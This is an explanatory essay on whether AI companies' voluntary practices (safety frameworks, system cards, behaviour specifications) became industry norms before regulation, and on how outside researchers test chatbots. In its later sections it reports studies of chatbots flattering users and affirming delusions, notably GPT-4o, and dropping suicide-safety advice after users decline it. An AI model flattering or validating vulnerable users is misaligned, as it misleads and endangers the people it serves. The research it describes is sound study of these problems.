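# Can AI products set safety norms for their industry before regulation, and what would sustain those norms?

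## What it means for a product to set a safety norm

A safety norm in the AI industry is a practice that companies expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. A company that drops the practice faces criticism or a penalty. These norms are unusually important in AI because chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before most binding rules on AI existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while California's SB 53, one of the first American laws aimed at the most capable models, dates from 2025.

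Regulation lags partly because legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. Another reason he gives is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

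Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, therefore spent those years deciding for themselves what to test and what to publish, under whatever pressure users, customers, staff, investors and critics could apply. It is unclear whether such pressure can produce lasting norms, and how far it can substitute for law.

### Habit, norm, code of conduct, regulation

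A safety practice that only one company follows is a habit rather than a norm. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, describing the dangers of its systems and its reasons for continuing to develop them. It shares the reports with its board, and outside parties can review them. But Anthropic set this schedule for itself, and a rival that doesn't publish such reports breaks no promise.

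A norm holds across companies. One example is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists cards for four of its models. Journalists and researchers now comment when a developer releases a major model without one.

A code of conduct is a written set of practices that companies sign or join. It may or may not include checks and penalties. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A signatory that breaks them risks embarrassment but not a fine.

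Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and that it or the courts enforce. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. "Before regulation" means before such rules exist for AI, but more general laws already apply. Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, and liability law lets injured people sue.

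A single practice can pass through all of these forms. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. OpenAI also wrote a framework, which it credits with helping to inspire the Seoul commitments. By 2025 California had made a published framework compulsory through SB 53. Anthropic now keeps one document to comply with SB 53 and other rules, alongside its original policy. It still describes the original policy as voluntary, and it revised that policy on its own authority in February 2026. Anything that appears only in the voluntary policy still depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep it there.

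### How to recognise a norm

Several companies may share a habit by coincidence, so a safety practice counts as a norm only if rivals adopt it, outsiders notice when it is missing, and a company that drops it loses customers, recruits, reputation or money. The last condition matters most, because companies will keep up almost any practice that requires no sacrifice, and their doing so is little evidence of a norm.

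A practice can win a rival's support without yet being a norm. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan begins with independent evaluators who would have the same access to a developer's systems as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would adopt such evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but committed to nothing specific, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At that point, one rival had promised to adopt the practice, and no company had faced consequences for going without it. System cards are closer to being a norm, since rivals publish them and critics look for them, but it is much less clear what consequences a company faces for failing to publish one.

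### What customers can do about it

A frontier developer sells much the same technology in several ways. Anyone can use a basic chat product for free, and subscribers pay a monthly fee for heavier use and stronger models. Businesses buy accounts for their staff or pay to connect their own software to a model, usually by the amount of text processed. Customers' needs also differ. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei contrasted customers who want the most powerful model for a difficult analysis with those who want a fast, cheap one to complete lines of code.

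Customers, investors and partners can in principle exert market discipline, which means pressuring a company by being able to take their money elsewhere, but some have much more of this power than others. A company loses no fees when a free user leaves. By contrast, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Those two customers could have moved roughly a billion dollars to a competitor.

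Market discipline, however, pushes a company towards what its customers want, which may not be safety. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive customers' usage and hence its revenue, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. A buyer who will leave for a stronger model gives the developer a reason to ship sooner. Investors have only a partial interest in safety, too. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted by the L.A. Times, said the more immediate issue was what misbehaving models mean for the companies' ability to grow. An investor who thinks this way will care more about an accident that drives customers away than about harm to third parties.

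In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A company can easily count cancelled subscriptions, but a cancellation doesn't show whether the customer objected to the price, a refusal or a false answer. Complaints give reasons, but they take effort to make, and a company can ignore them if nobody ever leaves.

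Hirschman also saw that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses its best-informed critics. And exit achieves little when every firm has the same fault, because the firms just swap unhappy customers. A person who quits one chatbot because it flatters gains nothing if the next one flatters too.

Exit and voice can also conflict. In the same 2024 interview, Amodei said that the loud complaints on social media differ greatly from what drives people to use a model. He thought most frustration was about problems such as weak or incomplete code, while a vocal minority objected to needless refusals and apologies. He is an interested party, but he has data that outsiders lack. If he was right, a developer that followed the complaints would build a different product from one that followed the usage figures, and neither group of users was asking for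 more caution.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has built its strategy on the idea of a "race to the top", the claim that a company which combines safety with commercial success pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices. Anthropic's company values in *Making AI systems you can rely on* include an instruction to "ignite" such a race and a statement that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility "and the market agrees". Amodei's September 2026 essay described the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that AI companies compete on safety.

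Amodei explained the mechanism most fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, using the example of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what is going on inside a model. Anthropic pursued it for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and published the results. Some recruits joined because of this work, and Amodei urged them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. Other companies then started interpretability teams. He thought some were inspired and others were afraid of looking less responsible. Once they had caught up, Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find something new to lead on, which is what should happen under this theory.

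In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when a few job candidates name a responsible practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

So the mechanism he describes in most detail is hiring. Scarce researchers who choose an employer partly on conscience are a different market from the people who pay for chat or coding tools, so their choices are weak evidence of what those customers will do. The hiring signal may also be misleading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) likes the dynamic but suspects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever they think the company values, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

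Amodei has also overstated how quickly other companies copied Anthropic's safety framework. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, he said the other companies all followed within a few months, but Meta took about seventeen months.

Anthropic is more careful when it addresses investors, making a much weaker claim than "the market agrees". Dagens PS reported that the company's prospectus predicted that the market will reward trustworthy AI, but also warned that safety work takes a lot of resources and brings an uncertain return.

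### Releasing models in order to learn

OpenAI makes a parallel argument for releasing models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment. When it built GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI expected human-level general AI to arrive in one jump. The only useful preparation would then be to treat each existing system with more caution than its abilities seemed to call for, and OpenAI at first held GPT-2 back. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the present one in real use, while society gets time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

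Amodei accepts much of the premise. He told the CFR audience that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. But a company can learn from releasing a model only while mistakes are small enough to recover from, and only if it looks for them. It also has to share what it finds, or its rivals and the public learn nothing. OpenAI concedes some of this, accepting that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might limit those to trusted users or controlled settings.

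Both companies profit if people believe these arguments. A customer who thinks that buying Claude makes the whole industry safer has an extra reason to buy it, and a developer that regards release as a safety measure has less reason to wait. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the presider, Michael Froman, asked Amodei about the cynical view that the talk of mission is all marketing. Amodei answered with decisions that had hurt Anthropic's business, including delaying the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. That is the right kind of evidence, because losing a head start hurts a company in a way that stating its values doesn't. But Amodei gave only a few examples, chose ones that flatter his own company, and drew them from years when much less money was at stake.

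### The case that success speeds up the race

Critics reply that commercial success mainly makes everybody go faster. When a careful company makes money, it shows investors that frontier models are profitable and forces competitors to answer each release with one of their own. thezvi argues that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead by example, induces others to join both races. He says it could set the same example from second place, and he considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all while a handful of companies, with Anthropic currently winning, race for market share and investors' cash. He holds that regulation shapes what markets reward.

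In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs the largest models, but acknowledged that such research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that the industry must slow down. Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS reported the company's explanation that the call to slow down applied to models able to automate AI research completely, which Opus 5.5 could not do. Yet according to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's share prospectus makes using AI to improve AI the core of its business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

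Both claims could be true at once, since the same success can persuade a rival to publish a safety framework and to order more chips. The dispute is hard to settle because it is very hard to measure how much more slowly rivals would have moved without Anthropic, or how many of the copied practices they would have adopted anyway.

On either view, a product can change an industry's norms only through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Suppose one chatbot tells people plainly that their business plan is weak, while its competitors offer praise. Somebody has to notice the difference and judge the blunt answer better, even though it is less pleasant. That judgment has to reach the developer as a reward or a punishment, such as a renewed subscription, a lost contract or a bad headline. Rivals then have to copy the behaviour itself, which is harder than making the same announcement. Finally,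 something has to hold companies to it, perhaps a purchasing contract, a signed code or a statute, or they will drop it the first time it costs them sales.

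## How one company's practice becomes expected of its rivals

The best-known account of how norms spread comes from the study of states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others that a practice is right. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other states join largely to look respectable. Eventually officials follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. They also thought some states matter more than others, since a ban on landmines achieves little if the countries that make and lay them stay out.

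In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued that people keep following a norm because they expect most others to follow it and believe that most others think they should. By her account, an AI company's managers will follow a norm of publishing system cards only if they expect most rivals to publish them and also think that researchers, customers or officials will hold a missing card against the company.

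### From publication to embarrassment

The process starts with something outsiders can see. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that such a system might create a race to the top if other frontier labs adopted it as a standard. If a developer runs a test in private, rivals can't copy it and critics can't notice when other companies don't run it. This is probably one reason documents spread through the industry more easily than laboratory procedures do.

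Somebody then has to compare the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six companies that promised a framework under the Seoul commitments and haven't published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade developers twice a year. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and has an entry for each under every practice, so gaps are easy to spot. Recruits and staff make the same comparisons less formally.

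A rival now has to copy the practice or explain why it hasn't. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card a few weeks earlier. It said the release was experimental, then published a card in mid-April after press criticism. Neither company argued that developers have no duty to publish such a document. These excuses are better evidence of a norm than the cards are, because a company needs an excuse only if it thinks others expect something of it.

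By July 2025, a missing model card was enough to make news. When xAI released Grok 4 without one, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a card about six weeks later. So criticism can get a company to publish a card, at least if it competes with its critics for researchers. But the penalty was a few weeks of embarrassment, and nobody has shown that xAI or Google lost customers over a missing card.

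### Three practices and their dates

Safety frameworks, system cards and behaviour specifications (public documents saying how a developer wants its models to behave) have spread at very different speeds.

| Practice | Date | Developer and document |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
| | December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (first version) |
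| | May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
| | June and July 2024 | Naver and Magic |
| | February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere; xAI (draft) |
| | By March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| | August 2025 | xAI (final version) |
| Model card or system card | October 2018 | Researchers, mostly at Google, propose the model card |
| | March 2023 | OpenAI, system card for GPT-4 |
| | July 2023 | Anthropic, model card for Claude 2; Meta, model card for Llama 2 |
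| | August 2025 | xAI, card for Grok 4, released in July |
| | October 2026 | Meta, card for Muse Wonder |
| Behaviour specification | May 2023 | Anthropic, constitution for Claude |
| | May 2024 | OpenAI, Model Spec |
| | January 2026 | Anthropic, new constitution |
| | October 2026 | OpenAI, Model Spec reorganised around five values |

OpenAI adopted its own version of the framework after three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after seventeen. xAI's final version came after twenty-three. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that twelve had published or updated frameworks during 2025.

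System cards have a longer and more complicated history, and Anthropic did not lead it. The original model card was a short form stating what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was far longer and described dangerous behaviour that outside experts had elicited from the model and what OpenAI had done about it. Anthropic called its documents model cards until February 2025, when it adopted OpenAI's term "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

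Behaviour specifications have hardly spread. OpenAI followed Anthropic after a year, but no other company did. The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine companies it assessed still had no detailed specification by June 2026. Meta had promised one that would include goals such as honesty and accepting shutdown, along with test results showing how well its models follow it.

Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold for a norm to tip is a loose guide when there are only nine companies in total. Still, five of them have safety frameworks and two have behaviour specifications, which fits the impression that only safety frameworks have tipped.

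### What the rivals copied

Safety frameworks have spread among AI companies more widely than the particular commitments in them or the conduct those commitments promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks element by element. All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. The commitments most likely to delay a release were among those most often left out. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it, without which a dangerous model can look harmless.

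Frameworks that share a name can also address different risks. Anthropic's deals with catastrophes such as biological weapons, while Cohere's deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere said that research on whether models might replicate themselves or act autonomously is too immature to build on. Outsiders can dispute that reasoning, but anyone who merely counts frameworks will treat Cohere's as equal to the rest.

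*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the substance of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

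Every provision behind the 54% was already in some rival's public document, which makes the companies' lower scores harder to explain by saying that aviation is too demanding a comparison for a young industry. The gap was widest for governance, such as audits and a named executive responsible for risk, where the best available provisions would have earned 75% and the median company earned 20%. Companies evidently took the idea of a framework from one another but left out many of the best provisions. The scores are limited, however, because they involve judgement and credit commitments without checking whether they are any good. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

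xAI is the clearest case of form without substance. Its framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results, yet, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it released Grok 4 without a card. The draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published the month after the model, no longer included them. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

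Evidence about whether other companies do what their frameworks promise comes mostly from the companies themselves. The institute surveyed them but can't check their answers. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that work was in progress.

System cards show a similar pattern, though they have somewhat more substance because each has to report on tests of a particular model. Meta's card for Muse Wonder covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of human control, much the same risks as its rivals' cards. It also reports that Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). With safeguards,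 Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. But it promised to publish a full report with more safety evaluations only later, so customers could use the model before outsiders could read all the evidence.

The common format can also hide gaps that every company shares. None of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. A norm of publishing a card before public release doesn't cover that internal use.

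OpenAI adopted Anthropic's practice of publishing a behaviour specification, but with different content. Anthropic's 2023 constitution listed 58 principles in about 1,200 words, some of them borrowed from rules that DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow. OpenAI's Model Spec grew to about 28,000 words and is organised around a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a business building on the model and a user conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then have to decide moral questions for everyone. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution favours good judgement over strict rules and lets Claude refuse morally abhorrent instructions, even from Anthropic.

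OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 grouped the Model Spec under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* described the move as an echo of Anthropic's approach. The comparison has some basis, because OpenAI wanted the new structure to explain why a model should act as it does, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported, and Anthropic had made much the same change in January. But Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Model Spec still consists of principles and rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. Zvi thought this contrast had, if anything, widened, since OpenAI had cut back passages telling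 the model to love humanity and be curious.

His reading rests on the text itself and is the more convincing of the two. The two companies now agree that a developer should publish such a document and give reasons for it, but they disagree about how a model should behave. A norm of publishing doesn't settle that disagreement or guarantee that models will behave as the document describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

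### Imitation or a common cause

Rivals moved after Anthropic did, but they may have been responding to the same advisers, governments or coming laws rather than to Anthropic.

Imitation explains OpenAI's safety framework better than it explains the other cases. The framework appeared three months after Anthropic's, when no law or international commitment required one, and the two companies compete for the same researchers. But METR had introduced the idea in 2023, before any company adopted it, and the British government was urging what it called responsible capability scaling. The government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the summit, welcomed the government's support and called on all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In its own submission, OpenAI said it was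 already working on one. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, responding to the government, or both.

Google DeepMind's case is harder to interpret. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts it among three companies that had detailed policies before the Seoul commitments. Its policy preceded them by only days, and Google would have known the summit was coming.

The summits explain most of the later adoptions better than Anthropic's example or customers do. The companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere all published theirs that month, as did xAI with a draft. If these companies had been reacting to Anthropic or to customers, their dates should have been scattered over the preceding year and a half. All twelve companies with frameworks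 had signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign them, have no framework.

One weakness of this evidence is that a company that already intended to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. The six signatories on METR's list also did not meet the deadline. Anthropic's example may have worked indirectly, since the commitments asked companies for roughly what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done. Governments probably would not have asked for frameworks in this form if none had existed. Anthropic hoped for something like this from the start. The Anthropic employee who posted *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* online in 2023 wrote that the company wanted companies and countries to build on each other's ideas.

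The expectation of legal requirements best explains why companies revised their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law requires a framework and, before each new frontier model is released, a report that includes the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Such a report is close to a system card. A company that publishes a system card today may be following a norm, obeying the law or both, so evidence from before 2026 is more useful for judging what the norm could achieve without the law.

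People also carry practices from one job to the next. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI while it was publishing model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so Anthropic had little need to learn the practice by studying a competitor. Advisers spread practices too. SaferAI helped G42, and METR publishes sample frameworks and offers to help companies write their own. Two frameworks may therefore resemble each other because the same outsiders advised both companies.

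Behaviour specifications come closest to a test of whether companies copy each other without outside pressure. No summit called for them, and no public rulebook did until July 2025, when the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called on signatories to include one in the reports they file with regulators. In the two years before that, one rival, OpenAI, followed Anthropic in publishing one. Even that is a doubtful example of imitation, because OpenAI had published a few pages of its guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour in February 2023, three months before Anthropic published its constitution.

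Rivals likely hold back from publishing a detailed specification because every user could check the product against it, while few people can test whether a framework's safeguards against biological weapons work. The difficulty of drafting one can't be the reason, since OpenAI has given up its copyright in the Model Spec and any company could take the text, change the names and publish it tomorrow. Google signed the European code and still had no detailed public specification in June 2026, which suggests that a duty to inform regulators need not lead companies to inform the public.

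Dated drafts and board papers could help separate these causes by showing whether a company began work after a rival's announcement, a government's request or its lawyers' warning of a new rule. Researchers could also study companies under only one of these pressures, such as a developer that sells nothing in California or Europe but recruits from the same pool as Anthropic. If that developer adopts the practice, law is unlikely to be the cause. Wording that a company shares with only one rival would suggest that rival's influence, provided the wording is absent from METR's samples.

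The evidence so far suggests that one or two close competitors probably adopted the practice in imitation of the leader, while most of the others adopted it because of government deadlines. This supports a more modest version of the race to the top than Anthropic's, in which the leader's example matters most as a practice that governments can ask other companies to match.

### Pressure on some and adoption by all

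Some critics accept that competition can make companies safer but argue that this doesn't solve the problem. Pressure works on a company that cares what the people applying it think, but catastrophic risk depends on every developer whose models could do great harm, including those that don't care. In July 2026, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had no framework: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Mistral and Z.ai had promised one by February 2025. More than a year later, being named on lists such as METR's had not led either company to produce one.

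Finnemore and Sikkink's point about landmines also applies to AI safety frameworks. Twelve adopters is impressive, but a framework from Naver or Cohere does little for safety if a company with a more dangerous model has none. Holdouts also affect the companies that have frameworks, because some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when competitors lack similar ones.

Defenders of the race to the top can answer that it was never supposed to be enough on its own. When one company adopts a practice, rivals can no longer tell legislators that it is impossible. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which also binds its large competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the more ambitious state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If so, companies' voluntary practices gave legislators a basis for bills they could pass.

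This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that market pressure could replace law. The quality of the early documents also becomes more important, because a legislature that copies companies' existing practices is likely to copy their gaps, and a framework without clear thresholds leaves a regulator little to enforce.

Another answer is that only the most capable developers need to adopt a practice, since they meet new dangers first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks. This protects people only while the companies without frameworks remain less capable, and only if the leaders use that time to find safeguards that the others later adopt. Z.ai still has no framework, although it has had since May 2024 to copy existing ones.

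## What public use and outside researchers reveal

A safety framework or system card is a developer's own account of its models. Once a model goes on sale, outsiders can check parts of that account, and they sometimes find faults that the developer didn't think to look for.

Having many users helps most with finding rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing that answer. In October 2025 Sam Altman put ChatGPT's users at 800 million a week. At one conversation each, about 800 of them would get the dangerous answer every week. Some users are also lonely, manic or suicidal, and talk to a chatbot for far longer than a paid tester would.

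### From a strange answer to a fix

Someone has to recognise a fault before anyone can fix it. That is easy when a chatbot explains how to do something plainly dangerous, but much harder when it agrees with a mistaken belief, because the person who holds the belief will probably think the answer is good. Many users who notice a problem just close the window. Others post a screenshot, which shows one answer without the conversation that led to it. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so another person who types the same question may get a harmless reply.

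Researchers can turn such anecdotes into evidence by putting the same questions to several products many times and counting the results. This can take months, and by then the developers may have replaced their models. A finding also has to reach someone at the developer who can act on it, through a report form, a personal contact or a newspaper. The developer may disagree that the behaviour is a fault, or decide that a fix would be too expensive, take too long or make the product less popular. If it does respond, it may block only the exact wording in the report. Unless an outsider then repeats the test, the public has to rely on the developer's claim that the product improved.

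Users can describe a problem for a long time before this process starts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts into recurring themes, then looked for themes that became more or less common around OpenAI's releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

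The researchers also built a monitoring method that could have detected the rise by October 2024. Wider public discussion began only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The warning signs were therefore public for about six months before that discussion, although important trends are easier to identify in hindsight.

OpenAI had much better data and could have looked for the same trend. When it did publish figures, in September 2025, it reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. ChatGPT handles so many messages that even this small share can involve a great many people. The Reddit posts are also biased, because the site's users are disproportionately young, male and educated, and people post about what strikes them as unusual. Nor can the posts show whether ChatGPT's behaviour got better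 or worse, because they record what users wrote about the model, not what it said to them.

### Whether chatbots improved

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A different language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded each reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

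In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn, more often than it pushed back. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each version tested, and the two graders agreed only moderately, but the difference between the models held with either grader's scores.

GPT-5 came out after months of news reports about chatbots that had encouraged users' delusions. Kirgis and colleagues reasonably conclude that companies' policy choices influence this behaviour, but the timing alone doesn't show whether publicity drove those choices. OpenAI had already had to withdraw an update that flattered users, and a new model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the press.

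The timing of a change in GPT-5's behaviour gives the publicity explanation some support. When tested in mid-August 2025, the version that OpenAI provides to software developers showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the proportions had reversed, though the model's name had not changed. In late August, The New York Times had reported on a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, and his parents had sued OpenAI. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether these events led it to change the model.

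Newer models don't always do better. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined the chatbot's suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept doing so. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one.

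The researchers tested an older and a newer version of five of the chatbots, and the newer version stopped refusing sooner each time. In the two pairs from OpenAI, the average number of refusals fell by about half. The researchers say they can't tell why from their data.

It is also unclear how much persistence is good. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, even though they had mostly stopped mentioning outside help. A developer might reasonably think that repeating a hotline number drives people away. Suicide-prevention training recommends an alternative, which is to ask what is stopping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included such a question.

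The law and outside testing probably help explain why the first replies are so uniform. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and researchers have concentrated on the same moment in the conversation. Neither the law nor the usual tests specify what should happen after a refusal, and the products have little in common at that stage. We would expect this pattern if developers mainly fix what other people check, but Nepal and colleagues have no data from before the law took effect.

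The results may also not apply to the apps that most people use. Nepal and colleagues tested the chatbots through an application programming interface, or API, which lets software send text to a model without the extra instructions and filters that an app may add. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended outside help, the behaviour in question, 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

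Public opinion is a poor substitute for tests like these. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some felt that they had lost a friend. GPT-5 was less likely to feed delusions, but a company that judged safety by Reddit sentiment would have rated it worse than GPT-4o.

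### Rankings of companies

Public rankings compare AI companies, whereas chatbot tests compare their products, and a ranking reduces a company's poor record to a single embarrassing score. The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to create reputational pressure, because competition may reward profits over safety.

An older ranking, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

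The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a ranking can change what companies do. The researchers asked developers to file transparency reports, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 points. Some companies set up internal procedures for producing the reports. This is stronger evidence than a score that happens to improve after publicity, because the companies prepared the reports specifically for the index.

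That cooperation didn't last. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and for six of those, including Anthropic, they had to gather the information themselves. Scores fell partly because the questions changed, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, but some companies also withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, but in 2025 it didn't, though it remained near the top of the ranking.

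The AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, harm already done, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling much more powerful systems. Grades range from F, worth 0 points, to A+, worth 4.3.

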